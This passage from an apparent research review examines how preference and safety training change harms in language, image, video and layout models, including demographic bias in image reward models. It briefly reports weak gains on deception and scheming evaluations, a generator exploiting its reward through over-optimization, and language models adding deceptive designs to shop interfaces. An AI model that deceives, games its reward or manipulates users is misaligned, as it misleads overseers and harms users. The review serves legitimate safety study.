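To see whether refusals explained the better scores, the researchers looked only at prompts that both models had answered. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 points. But seven of the 20 evaluations measured traits that the training had directly rewarded. On the other 13, the average gain works out to 0.061, and on three tests of deception and scheming it was no more than 0.011. Leaving out refusals may understate the benefit, since refusing to take part in deception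 can be the right response. Even so, there is little evidence in these three tests that the model became more honest in the answers it gave.

Safety training can also make a model less capable. OpenAI found no such loss in its trait-trained model, which matched or beat the baseline on tests of science, mathematics, programming and instruction following. In the Anthropic study, the best methods for all ten failures made the small models worse at following precise instructions, and for five of the failures the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. These methods still passed the capability check because it had too few questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

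## Experiments on image and video models

Preference training and safety-targeted training also have different effects on image and video models. Pictures add a difficulty because some harms appear only across many outputs. For example, a generator that almost never draws a woman when asked for a doctor repeats a stereotype, even though any one picture of a male doctor is harmless.

### How developers use preference scores

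Developers use the scores of image reward models in four ways:

- They filter training data, dropping the pictures that score badly.
- They fine-tune a generator's weights so that its pictures score higher.
- They steer a single generation, either by best-of-N sampling or by adjusting the random noise that a picture starts from.
- They rank finished generators against each other.

Because of the last use, a fault in the score can escape notice. A generator trained to exploit the fault will also rank higher.

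The best-known reward models were trained on different kinds of human judgments. PickScore was trained on choices by website visitors, who typed a prompt and clicked the picture they preferred. For HPS, annotators ranked pictures on quality and fit to the prompt, with quality first. ImageReward's annotators rated pictures on fit, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking them, but the model returns one overall score. PickScore and HPS are both fine-tuned from CLIP, an older model that measures how well a picture matches a text.

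### What the scores reward

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested these four models for demographic bias, along with a predictor of aesthetic quality and VQAScore, which asks a vision model whether a picture shows what the prompt describes. In the first half of the audit, they left three fast open generators unchanged and searched for the starting noise that gave the highest score:

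$$\varepsilon^{*} = \arg\max_{\varepsilon}\; R\big(G(\varepsilon, x),\, x\big)$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $\varepsilon$ the noise, $x$ the prompt and $R$ the reward model. The search took 100 small steps, each moving the noise in the direction that raised the score. The researchers then compared the first picture with the last.

One set of prompts described full-body photos of men and women in everyday situations, such as holding a book or eating a pizza. An automatic classifier marked each image as sexualized or not. Maximising PickScore raised the rate of sexualized images by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. Such classifiers may flag women's bodies more readily than men's, but a separate measure of visible skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

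Another set of prompts named an occupation but no race or gender. The researchers searched for noise that made the generator draw, for example, a Black woman from the prompt for a doctor. They then maximised each model's score and classified the person again by comparing the picture with photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender. Maximising either the HPS or the ImageReward score turned more than 80% of the images of Black subjects into ones classified as White. Across all non-White subjects, the share was 89.2% for HPS, 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Images of White subjects were nearly always still classified as White.

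Some of this drift could come from the starting noise. The generators rarely draw a Black woman from a neutral prompt, so the noise that produces one is unusual, and any disturbance might return the picture to the generator's default. But when the researchers minimised the score instead, which also disturbs the noise, non-White subjects kept their classification more often. At least part of the drift therefore depends on whether the score is maximised or minimised.

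In the second half of the audit, which involved no optimisation, the researchers scored matched sets of pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, even with negative captions such as "dishonest". VQAScore ranked White subjects highest with positive captions and much lower with negative ones. The gender gaps were largest for occupations, where scores for women and men followed the actual share of women in each US job. The matching was imperfect, since some pictures also differed in details such as earrings or facial hair.

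The covariance result implies that a trait that raises the score should become more common when developers train on that score. Unlike retraining, noise search leaves the model's weights unchanged, so its effects don't carry over to the next picture and reach only users whose software runs the search. It also raises the score of one picture at a time, whereas fine-tuning must find a single set of weights that works for many prompts, often with a penalty for moving away from the original model. A trait could therefore grow faster under noise search than under training. It could also grow more slowly, because noise search can only find pictures that the generator could already draw. The audit is good evidence of whether these scores make a trait more or less common, but its percentages are not predictions of what a retrained model would do.

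### Attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced one bias from raters to retrained generators. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and led them to believe that AI had generated every face, though half were photographs of real people. Participants ranked the faces either by image quality or by their own aesthetic preference, then rated how attractive each face was from 0 to 100.

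The real photographs should have differed little in fidelity, so the researchers looked at how participants had ordered the two real faces in each set. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, though the effect was weaker when they were asked to judge quality. However, they rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so ranking a picture highly may have led them to rate the face as more attractive.

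Public leaderboards convert choices like these into Elo ratings, a chess system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate a contest between the more attractive generated faces and the less attractive real ones. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning about two-thirds of comparisons. When the researchers matched attractive real faces against less attractive generated ones, the real faces led by only about 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. The results show that a generator could climb a leaderboard by drawing better-looking people, but because the contest used selected pictures, we can't infer from it how any real leaderboard currently ranks generators.

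Reward models trained on human preferences had the same bias. The researchers edited 40 facial features one at a time and measured how strongly each change correlated with the score. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation for PickScore, two versions of HPS, and MPS, at between 0.49 and 0.68. It ranked fourth for ImageReward, at 0.30, perhaps because its instructions put less weight on personal taste. CLIP showed no such pattern, which suggests that the bias came from the preference data.

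Preference-aligned generation can override an explicit prompt. With the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α produced faces that an automatic rater scored at 0.15 for attractiveness on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rose to 0.87 after 20 steps of noise search to increase the score from HPSv2.1, a later version of HPS that is supposed to reward fit to the prompt as well as beauty.

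In this audit, unlike the first, the researchers also retrained models. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator from 2022, on HPSv2.1, and a smaller face generator on PickScore. During training, the faces from both models became more attractive on average, and noticeably younger and more female. Mannering and colleagues cite research linking idealised faces to body dissatisfaction, but they did not measure effects on viewers.

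They also tried correcting each score to remove its dependence on attractiveness. For one generator, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and the newest HPS model's score from 0.33 to 0.09. They tested the correction only on scores, so we don't yet know whether a generator trained on the corrected scores would draw more ordinary faces.

### How preference training changes who appears

The skin tones in generated pictures provide another test with retrained weights. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, a project from Pinterest and MIT, trained Stable Diffusion 2 to score well on ImageReward, using 1.5 million prompts from real users. People preferred the new model's pictures to the original's 80.3% of the time. To measure balance, the researchers sorted the people in the pictures into four skin tones and calculated

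$$\sqrt{\sum_{a}\left(p_a - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2}$$

where $p_a$ is the share of pictures showing tone $a$. The result is 0 for an even split and about 0.87 if everyone has the same tone. Preference training raised it from 0.567 to 0.659. If one tone dominated and the other three shared the rest equally, that would mean a rise in the dominant tone from 74% to 82%. The pictures pleased people more and represented fewer of them.

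Preference training does not always have this effect. *PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024) compared SDXL, a later open generator, with a version trained by DPO on people's choices between pictures. On prompts that named no gender or race, the DPO version had less gender imbalance than the original on a similar measure (0.294 versus 0.417), but only slightly less racial imbalance (0.642 versus 0.666).

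*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why the direction varies. The study fine-tuned the same video generator separately on three reward models. The prompts described people from seven ethnic groups doing 42 everyday activities, such as baking or reading, without specifying gender. To label the gender and ethnicity of the person shown, the study combined votes from three vision-language models. In a check on 400 videos, these labels correlated with human judgments at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity.

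The table converts the study's bias scores into shares of videos. The last column comes from prompts that named no ethnicity either.

| Reward model used in training | Gender that the reward model scored higher | Videos showing men | Videos showing White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | Men, strongly | 96% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | Women, slightly | 61% | 93% |
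| PickScore | Women, slightly | 69% | 88% |

The generator's gender balance moved in the direction of the reward model each time. Two of the three reward models made the balance more even, although the paper's abstract says that alignment strengthens bias. Cai and colleagues also compared two pairs of released models, in which the share of men rose slightly after alignment, from 74% to 76% in one pair and from 88% to 92% in the other.

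To test the cause directly, the researchers built a dataset of 2.94 million pairs of pictures in which the picture of a man was always marked as preferred, and a second dataset with the preferences reversed. Training on the first raised the share of men in the model's output from 90% to 98%, and training on the second lowered it to 65%. Since the two datasets differed only in the preferred gender, this is strong evidence that preference data can determine who appears.

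The ethnicity results are harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues report how far each group's share deviates from an even split, but their figures add up only if the split includes just the groups that appeared in that model's videos. HPSv2.1 seems to reduce the overrepresentation of White people from 0.64 to 0.43, yet their share of the videos rose from 89% to 93%. The deviation fell because two of the four groups had disappeared, which raised the even split from 25% to 50%.

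The reward models' scores for ethnicity did not predict this. In the study's test, HPS's scores differed only slightly by ethnicity, and none of the differences favoured White people. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked White subjects highest, but they used different pictures and prompts, so how strongly HPS favours White people may depend on the test.

Better balance in numbers can also hide worse portrayals. PickScore made the videos more balanced by gender, but in the noise experiments it sexualized women more than any other score did. Cai and colleagues did not measure sexualization, but they found that preference training made a person's apparent gender more stable from frame to frame. With HPSv2.0, the share of videos in which apparent gender never changed rose from 88.5% to 98.3%. Viewers would probably see this as better quality, though it came with a stronger bias towards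 men.

### Fairness as a separate target

The results change when developers make fairness part of the objective. Zhang and colleagues generated 16 images for each prompt and rewarded the whole batch for an even mix of skin tones. They tested this reward alone, then together with ImageReward and a third reward for including all the objects named in a prompt.

| Training reward | ImageReward score (higher is better) | Skin-tone imbalance (lower is better) |
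|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.273 | 0.567 |
| Human preference | 0.783 | 0.659 |
| Even skin tones | 0.093 | 0.479 |
| All three together | 0.701 | 0.499 |

Joint training kept 84% of the gain in the preference score and made the distribution of skin tones more even than in the original model. Training only for an even distribution lowered the preference score. The ImageReward figures may overstate the improvement in quality, because the models were trained on the same score. Still, Zhang and colleagues show that preference training did not have to make the distribution less even.

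In one check by Li, Singh and Grover, only 6 of 100 pictures for the prompt "doctor" showed women, and none of 100 did for "engineer". Ordinary preference data cannot capture a preference for balance, because each comparison is between one picture and another. The researchers therefore trained SDXL on many pairs of picture sets. In each pair, the set marked as the winner came from prompts that named a range of identities, such as "Asian male engineer", and the other set came from the plain prompt.

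Gender imbalance fell from 0.417 to 0.184, roughly a shift from an 80–20 split to 63–37. Racial imbalance fell from 0.666 to 0.258. Automatic quality scores stayed about level, and human judges found the pictures fairer and of roughly equal quality. When a prompt specified a gender and race, the model still drew them correctly 98% of the time. Fine-tuning on the winning pictures without comparing them with the losing ones reduced the imbalance less and made the pictures fit their prompts less well.

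Both 2024 fairness studies used classifiers that assign people to a few fixed groups. Li, Singh and Grover acknowledge that their gender classifier leaves out non-binary people and that an even split is not always the right target. It would be the wrong target for a prompt about American presidents of the 1800s, for example.

### Safety as a separate target

*SAFESORA* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from Peking University, was an early attempt to separate safety from quality in video. Crowdworkers compared two videos made from the same prompt and said which was more helpful and, separately, which was less harmful. The dataset has 51,691 such comparisons. On prompts that might lead to harmful videos, the two judgments conflicted 53.39% of the time. Unrelated judgments would conflict about half the time, so on these prompts the more helpful video was no more likely to be the safer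 one.

Labeling helpfulness and harmlessness separately did not produce a safer generator, however. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model for each, then fine-tuned a video generator on a weighted sum of the two scores. Its videos became clearly more helpful, but their harmlessness changed little. Part of the difficulty is that a video generator, unlike a chatbot, has no obvious way to refuse a harmful request, and a video that faithfully follows a harmful prompt is itself harmful. When Dai and colleagues gave harmful prompts to four open generators, most of the harmless videos were harmless because the generator had failed to follow the prompt. For models like these, following instructions better would make harmful outputs more common unless something else prevented them.

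A newer image experiment made safety part of the reward and measured a large improvement. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, retrained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. Their method addresses the problem that rewarding fit to an unsafe prompt also rewards an unsafe picture. CLIP-style models represent texts and pictures as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and score a picture by how closely its embedding matches the prompt's. Kumar and colleagues calculated a "safe direction", $v$, from the difference between safe and unsafe descriptions. For unsafe prompts, they moved the text in that direction before comparing:

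$$r = z_{\text{image}} \cdot \frac{z_{\text{text}} + \alpha v}{\lVert z_{\text{text}} + \alpha v \rVert}$$

Here $z_{\text{image}}$ and $z_{\text{text}}$ are the two embeddings, and $\alpha$, set to 0.5, controls how far the text embedding moves. A picture then scores well if it matches a safer version of the request.

On 4,703 prompts chosen to draw out inappropriate pictures, the model's share of inappropriate pictures fell from 48.9% to 18.07%, and the number of exposed body parts found by a detector fell from 646 to 31. The unsafe prompts used in training were about nudity, but the rates for other harms also fell, from 46.3% to 17.3% for violence and from 47.9% to 15.9% for self-harm. This resembles the wider gains from OpenAI's health-only training.

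A stricter variant cut the nudity count further, to 15, but 33.43% of its pictures were still inappropriate overall, so judging safety by one measure can mislead. The paper's abstract reports the variant's 15 detections alongside the main model's 18.07% rate of inappropriate pictures, although no single version achieved both.

The effect on quality was mixed. The main model became better at drawing the objects and arrangements described in prompts, partly because its training included similar prompts. But the distance between its ordinary pictures and a reference set of real photographs rose from 37 to 52 on a standard measure. Kumar and colleagues attribute the increase to training on generated pictures and do not regard the measure as a direct test of visual quality.

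Training in this experiment may also have made the model's portrayal of people less varied. The reward came from HPSv2, and both audits found bias in HPS models, towards White subjects in one and attractive faces in the other. The main safety tests covered nudity and inappropriate content, so they would not have detected such a change.

These results support extending the claim about ordinary requests to prompts that invite harmful pictures. Deliberate attacks are a harder test. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that its method reduced the success rate of several kinds of attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 12.2%, while the pictures matched their prompts only slightly less well. About one attack in eight still produced an unsafe picture.

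Developers also have to decide whose limits safety training should apply. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposes adjusting the limits to each user. Lei and colleagues created 1,000 simulated users with different ages, religions and states of health, and had a language model infer what each would want to avoid. In the training comparisons, a violent picture is labelled worse if the user's profile bans violence and better if the profile allows it. Closer alignment is therefore meant to produce more violent pictures for some users. This may suit an artist or a medical teacher, but it doesn't take into account other people whom a picture could harm. Lei and colleagues don't personalize the limits on some categories, such as illegal content.

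There appear to be no solid measurements of harm before and after preference training or safety training for generators of speech, music and other audio. The image results are a poor guide to audio because some of the main risks are different. For example, a cloned voice can deceive a listener even when the words are harmless and the recording sounds excellent.

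## Evidence from layout and interface generation

Layout models arrange elements on a screen, a page or a floor plan, and a bad layout can stop someone from cancelling a subscription or leaving a room. Developers have trained these models on designers' preferences and on rules that a program can check. They have mostly measured how the results look, so the evidence concerns quality more than harm.

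### How a layout can do harm

A layout model usually outputs a list of boxes, each with a type (such as button or image), a position and a size. *SchemaGUI* (Dong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a language model builds an interface from commands such as "add a button", each with coordinates, dimensions and a text label. Room models place furniture in the same way, and floor-plan models draw each room as a polygon. Models that write web code also set colours, fonts and wording.

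Some harmful layouts are mistakes, and others are intentional. Dong and colleagues found that models handled the format better than the geometry. The open model Qwen3.5-27B wrote usable commands for 99.6% of tasks but averaged 75.3% on a score for correct positions and sizes. If two buttons overlap, a user may press the wrong one. Intentionally harmful layouts include deceptive designs, also called dark patterns, which steer people into choices against their interests, for instance by hiding the way to cancel. Training for quality could plausibly reduce mistakes, but it may not reduce deceptive designs, because these can also be tidy, modern and easy to read.

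The output format limits which harms a study can detect.

| Harm | Example | What a check needs to know | What typed boxes record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden control | A membership page with no visible way to cancel | What each button does | Nothing, unless the boxes have labels |
| Unreadable warning | Pale grey text on white | Colour, font size and wording | The size of the text box |
| Control that some people cannot use | A tiny button, or an icon with no description for blind users' screen-reading software | Size, and descriptions in the code | Size |
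| Blocked route | A wardrobe in front of a door | Where the furniture and doors are | Everything needed, if the model's input includes the doors |

### Learning from designers' corrections

In *Leveraging Human Revisions for Improving Text-to-Layout Models* (2023), Xie, Cheng and colleagues at Google Research hoped that preference training would make generated phone screens better and possibly safer. They started with PLay, a diffusion model that turns a description such as "a login screen" into a layout. PLay was trained on almost 60,000 screens from early Android apps, so its layouts looked dated.

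Four professional designers corrected PLay's layouts in Figma, a common design program. They were asked to make the layouts aesthetic and coherent. They could move, resize, add, remove or relabel elements, and a plugin recorded each step. A full revision took a median of about eight minutes. The experiments used 836 revised layouts, 645 of them for training. The layout format doesn't include colour or font, so changes to these were not captured. Of the captured edits, about 90% rearranged elements and 10% resized them.

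Xie and colleagues wanted a reward that reflected how much correction a layout still needed, and not only which of two layouts was better. For each intermediate layout $\ell$, they measured its distance $d$ from the designer's final version $\ell^*$ and trained a reward model to predict that distance:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\hat d_\phi(\ell) - d(\ell,\ell^*)\big)^2\right], \qquad r(\ell) = -\hat d_\phi(\ell)$$

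Here $\hat d_\phi$ is the predicted Chamfer distance, so a layout that needs little correction gets a high reward. In its usual form, this distance pairs each point in one set with the nearest point in the other and averages the gaps. Because real revisions were scarce, the researchers first trained the reward model on artificial revisions, made by randomly moving, resizing, adding and dropping elements in finished layouts.

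This reward measures how far a designer moves each element, but not the consequences of the move. If a designer moves a decorative picture and a cancel button by the same amount, the two corrections count about equally. The artificial examples also trained the reward model to penalise random disorder, which is not what makes a screen deceptive.

Xie and colleagues then trained PLay to earn a higher reward, adjusting only the last ten steps of the process that turns noise into a layout. When they also trained earlier steps, the model lost variety and exploited the reward, the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured in language models. For comparison, they fine-tuned PLay directly on the final revisions (SFT) and tried two other rewards. One predicted how much editing time a layout still needed, and the other came from preference pairs in which the final version always ranked above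 the earlier ones.

| Layouts | FID (lower is better) | DocSim (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| PLay before further training | 76.6 ± 0.3 | 0.31 ± 0.002 |
| SFT on designers' revisions | 68.9 ± 0.6 | 0.26 ± 0.01 |
| RLHF, distance reward | 68.8 ± 0.5 | 0.28 ± 0.01 |
| RLHF, editing-time reward | 70.1 ± 0.8 | 0.27 ± 0.03 |
| RLHF, preference reward | 72.4 ± 2.6 | 0.31 ± 0.02 |
| Designers' own revisions | 63.1 ± 3.0 | 0.16 ± 0.01 |

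FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how much the general visual features of two sets of images differ. DocSim measures how similar documents are in structure. Both compare the layouts with designers' revisions that the researchers had kept out of training.

Further training clearly brought PLay's output closer to the designers' own revisions, as measured by FID. SFT closed about 57% of the gap, and the best version of RLHF closed about 58%. The difference is 0.1 FID points, well within the error margins, so these results are no evidence that RLHF worked better than simply imitating the designers with SFT.

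The models rank in almost the reverse order on DocSim. Xie and colleagues treat RLHF's lead over SFT here as a sign that RLHF aligns models better with human values. But PLay did at least as well on DocSim before any of this training, and the designers' own revisions scored far lower than any of the models. The researchers suggest that designers' layouts vary too much in style to score well. If so, DocSim does not show how well a model matches designers, and RLHF's lead over SFT is little evidence of better alignment. Xie and colleagues also compared examples by eye and found the RLHF layouts more coherent, but they did not ask independent designers or users to rate them.

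Better data and a stronger starting model seem to matter more than the RLHF step. In a follow-up, *Revision Matters*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2024) collected a cleaner set of revisions about five times as large and used only supervised training. PLay reached an FID of 31.8 on the new data, and Google's Gemini 1.5 reached 22.3. These scores are not strictly comparable with the old ones because the team also changed the sample size for FID. Neither study measured whether the screens were safer to use.

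### "Possibly safety" and the designer's check

In their broader impact statement, Xie and colleagues write that aligning generative models with human values may help create safe, trustworthy models. They hope their method can "improve the quality and possibly safety of generated layouts". They write that RLHF should reduce dangerous outputs, and that designers can then fix or discard unsuitable layouts before anyone uses them.

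The experiment did not test the first safeguard, because Xie and colleagues did not define a dangerous layout or count such layouts before and after training. Their hope is still reasonable for some faults. If designers consistently repaired a dangerous arrangement, layouts with that fault would be further from the final versions and earn lower rewards. The covariance result predicts that training would then make the fault rarer. But the designers' instructions were about appearance and coherence, and the format could not represent a pale warning or a misleading button label.

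The second safeguard, human review, does not depend on alignment, because a designer could check PLay's original layouts too. If a share $p$ of drafts has a dangerous fault and reviewers catch a share $c$ of those faults, the share of layouts that reach users with a fault is

$$p\,(1-c)$$

Suppose training cuts the share of faulty drafts from 10% to 5%, and reviewers still catch 80% of them. The share of faulty layouts that reach users then falls from 2% to 1%. But if the new drafts look so polished that reviewers check them less carefully and catch only 60%, the share returns to 2%. Wen and colleagues found something similar with text, where judges accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. Nobody appears to have measured the catch rate $c$ for generated layouts.

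Review also works only if someone checks the model's output before users see it. Xie and colleagues intended their layouts as starting points for designers, not for direct release to a large audience. A product that generates a new screen for each user on the spot has no designer to catch faults.

Asking the model to check its own work may not be a good replacement for human guidance. When Li, Cheng and colleagues fed a model's layouts back to it for revision, it soon began to repeat itself, and some layouts got worse. When they instead gave the model several of a human designer's intermediate edits, its FID fell from 23.2 to 10.5, compared with about 6 for the designers. This is good evidence that human guidance improves how layouts look, but it doesn't show how well people or models catch harmful ones.

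### Training on what people prefer

Later work has used far more human judgments, still mainly about quality. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-Layout*, had experienced annotators label 100,000 generated posters and document pages as qualified or unqualified. A model trained on these labels agreed with people on 85.5% of test layouts, while GPT-4o agreed on 61.6%. The researchers then used this evaluator to train a layout generator with a variant of DPO. In the notation introduced earlier for DPO, the loss for one pair is

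$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l) - \big(e^{\delta} - e^{-\delta}\big)\Big)$$

where $\delta$ is the gap between the evaluator's scores for the two layouts. A wide gap makes the training push the winner and loser further apart. This partly answers the objection that ordinary comparisons do not record how much better the winner is. But "better" still refers to overall quality, so the method does not separate a slightly ugly poster from one that hides the price.

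Human judges passed 67.4% of the trained generator's layouts, compared with 40.3% for an open model trained on the same four kinds of layout task. Some of this improvement may bear on safety, since unreadable text was one reason for a layout to fail. But layouts also failed for poor alignment and clutter, so the higher pass rate does not show that text became easier to read. Many of the layouts were advertisements, where terms that a shopper needs to see may make the design look worse.

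*ALIGNUI* (Liu, Sra and Xiao, 2026) aligns interfaces with users' preferences without training the model. The researchers asked 50 people which controls they preferred for eight image-editing tasks, such as a slider or preset buttons for changing brightness. They then gave GPT-4o these 720 preferences as reference material for choosing controls in six new tasks. More than 70 other people compared the results with controls the model had chosen unaided, and rated the guided ones as closer to their preferences. Participants also saw the model's written reasons for each choice, so some may have judged the reasons as much as the controls.

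One of the three qualities Liu and colleagues asked about, predictability, bears on safety. They define a predictable control as one that gives results without surprises, and such a control should cause fewer accidents. But they recorded which controls people thought were predictable and did not count the mistakes people made with them. A study of a medical device or a banking app would need to count those mistakes.

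These methods also assume that people broadly agree on what makes a good interface. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked 20 professional designers to compare the same 600 pairs of phone screens, generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, two designers preferred the same screen only 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25.

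Agreement was highest for forms (72%) and lowest (54–57%) for a group that included login screens and pages of terms and conditions. Poor design on these screens can cause people to lose money or privacy. If designers' choices there are close to chance, a reward model trained on those choices can learn little from them.

Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on closely contested pairs. Their reasons fell into six common themes, including readability, colour and contrast, a modern look, and main buttons that stand apart from secondary options. Readability and contrast would help many people with poor eyesight. Favouring prominent main buttons could help or harm users, depending on what the button does. A prominent button on a camera screen helps people take a picture, but a prominent "Keep my membership" beside a faint "Cancel" on a cancellation page is a classic deceptive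 design. A reward model that has learned to favour strong main buttons may score that page highly.

Peng and colleagues found that a model trained on one designer's data predicted that designer's choices better than a model trained on 20 times as much data from all the designers. Such training helps a model match a designer's taste, but it does not protect the people who will use the screen, whose interests may differ from those of the designer or the company that ordered it.

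### Training on rules that a program can check

A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check, such as whether two rooms overlap, rather than anyone's taste. The check avoids disagreement between raters and can identify a specific fault. How much the reward improves safety depends on which faults the developers choose to check for.

Lara, Milios and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained the open model Llama 3.3 to draw floor plans. They first fine-tuned it on real homes and then used reinforcement learning with the reward

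$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if rooms overlap or the file is invalid} \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,r_{\text{conn}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \dfrac{|A - A^*|}{A^*}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_{\text{conn}}$ measures whether the right rooms connect, $A$ is the total floor area, and $A^*$ is the area the user asked for. Any overlap sets the whole reward to zero, so the model cannot make up for it by doing well on the other measures.

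Reinforcement learning cut the share of plans with an overlap from 12% to 3% for five-room homes and from 37% to 13% for eight-room homes. In both cases, the researchers generated ten plans for each request and kept the one with the least overlap. When the fully trained model generated only one plan per request, 26% of the eight-room plans had an overlap. Much of the low final rate therefore comes from an automatic check after generation, which would also work with a model trained without reinforcement learning. The average error in the size of individual rooms rose slightly, from 8% to 10% for eight-room homes. The reward covered the total area but not the area of each room.

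A plan with overlapping rooms cannot be built, and a builder would probably notice the error. A plan that looks fine but leaves no way out in a fire is more dangerous. Lara and colleagues warn that their rewards do not check escape routes, accessibility, structural constraints or local building codes. The study shows that a model can learn a geometric rule from a verifiable reward, but the model did not learn the rules that protect occupants.

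Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning an Interior Layout Policy in a Domain Specific Language Action Space*, come closer to measuring safety. Their model, LayoutDSL, places furniture in rooms with doors and windows, and two of its five rewards concern physical access. The forbidden-placement score is 1 if no furniture stands in the clear zone in front of a door and no tall cabinet stands in front of a window, and 0 otherwise. The reachability score is

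$$r_{\text{REA}} = \mathbf{1}\!\left\{\frac{A_{\max}}{A_{\text{free}}} \ge 0.99\right\}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\cdot\min\!\left(\frac{n}{7},\,1\right)$$

The first factor is 0 if furniture cuts off more than 1% of the free floor from the rest, and 1 otherwise. Each $s_k$ is the share of the space needed to use an item, such as the area in front of a wardrobe, that is free. The last factor lowers the score of any room where the number of pieces of furniture, $n$, is below seven.

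The table gives average scores on 60 real rooms, where 1 is the best possible result.

| Check | Original model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture does not collide | 0.365 | 0.715 | 0.967 |
| Furniture stays inside the room | 0.050 | 0.667 | 0.867 |
| Doors and windows stay clear | 0.400 | 0.716 | 0.733 |
| People can reach everything | 0.621 | 0.576 | 0.958 |
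| Arrangement suits the room | 0.350 | 0.750 | 0.867 |

SFT slightly lowered reachability while improving everything else, and reinforcement learning then raised reachability to nearly 1. This is strong evidence that rewarding an access rule can improve access as measured by that rule. The result for doors and windows is much weaker. Each room either passes or fails this check, so the rise from 0.716 to 0.733 means one more room out of 60 passed, and 16 still failed after all the training.

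The reachability score includes a factor for the amount of furniture because an almost empty room has no blocked routes, just as a chatbot that refuses everything gives no harmful answers. When Lu, Zhang and colleagues left this factor out of the training, the model placed fewer objects and its reachability score was lower, at 0.737. Part of the difference comes from the formula, which gives a room with three easily reached pieces of furniture only 0.43, even though the room is safe to walk through. Without the factor, the model kept doors and windows clear slightly more often, with a score of 0.783, so fuller rooms, though more useful, may block a few more exits.

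The average over all the checks can also rise while the score on one of them falls. Another version of the model predicted coordinates directly instead of describing each item's position relative to a wall or another item. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 0.647 to 0.749, while its score for suiting the room fell from 0.650 to 0.383.

All these scores come from the formulas the researchers used in training, and nobody tested whether people could move through the rooms. The definition of a connected floor includes no minimum width, so a floor joined only by a gap too narrow for a wheelchair might still count as connected. Unlike the preference studies, though, this study measures specific hazards before and after training.

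### Deceptive designs in generated shops

*Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on harmful interfaces. It audited 1,296 online-shop components that language models had written in web code. In the first of its two studies, four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) each produced 15 kinds of component, such as a shopping cart or a page for cancelling a membership. The researchers made every request six times under each of three sets of instructions, which gave 1,080 components. They also asked each model to explain its design choices and to describe what would make the component appear.

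Annotators with a background in interaction design compared every component with a published list of deceptive designs, and counted a design as deceptive only if at least two annotators agreed. They found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of the components and two or more in 30.6%. All 72 banners for special offers had at least one, as did 82% of the cancellation pages, but only 6% of the search panels did.

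The goals stated in the prompt also mattered. With no stated goal, 52.5% of components were deceptive. The rate rose to 68.3% when the prompt listed business goals, such as maximising sales and the time users spend on the site. It fell to 46.7% when the prompt listed goals for users, such as clear feedback and efficient use, but this fall was not statistically significant. Because everything else in the prompts stayed the same, the increase is good evidence that ordinary commercial instructions make these models produce more deceptive designs.

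In the second study, the researchers looked for instructions that would reduce the problem. They tested three new prompts on two of the models and six kinds of component, with 72 components for each prompt. They then compared these components with the matching ones from the first study.

| Instruction in the prompt | Components with a deceptive design |
|---|---|
| No stated goal | 54.2% |
| Usability goals for users | 56.9% |
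| Avoid deceptive designs | 48.6% |
| Avoid six described kinds of deception | 45.8% |
| Respect twelve human values, such as privacy and informed consent | 38.9% |

The prompt based on human values produced the lowest rate of deceptive components, but the differences between the five prompts were not statistically significant ($p = 0.21$). Comparing only the values prompt and the prompt with no stated goal gives a $p$-value of about 0.07, before correcting for testing several prompts. The whole improvement came from Gemini, whose deceptive components fell from 22 to 11 out of 36, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17. The values prompt is therefore promising for some models, but it has not been shown to work in general.

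Usability goals may have failed because they overlap with deceptive techniques. For example, some models used vivid colours on sales banners to meet the goal of high visibility. Chen, Shen and colleagues suggest that guiding users efficiently towards an action can become manipulation when the seller chooses the action. Designers' preference for prominent main buttons carries the same risk.

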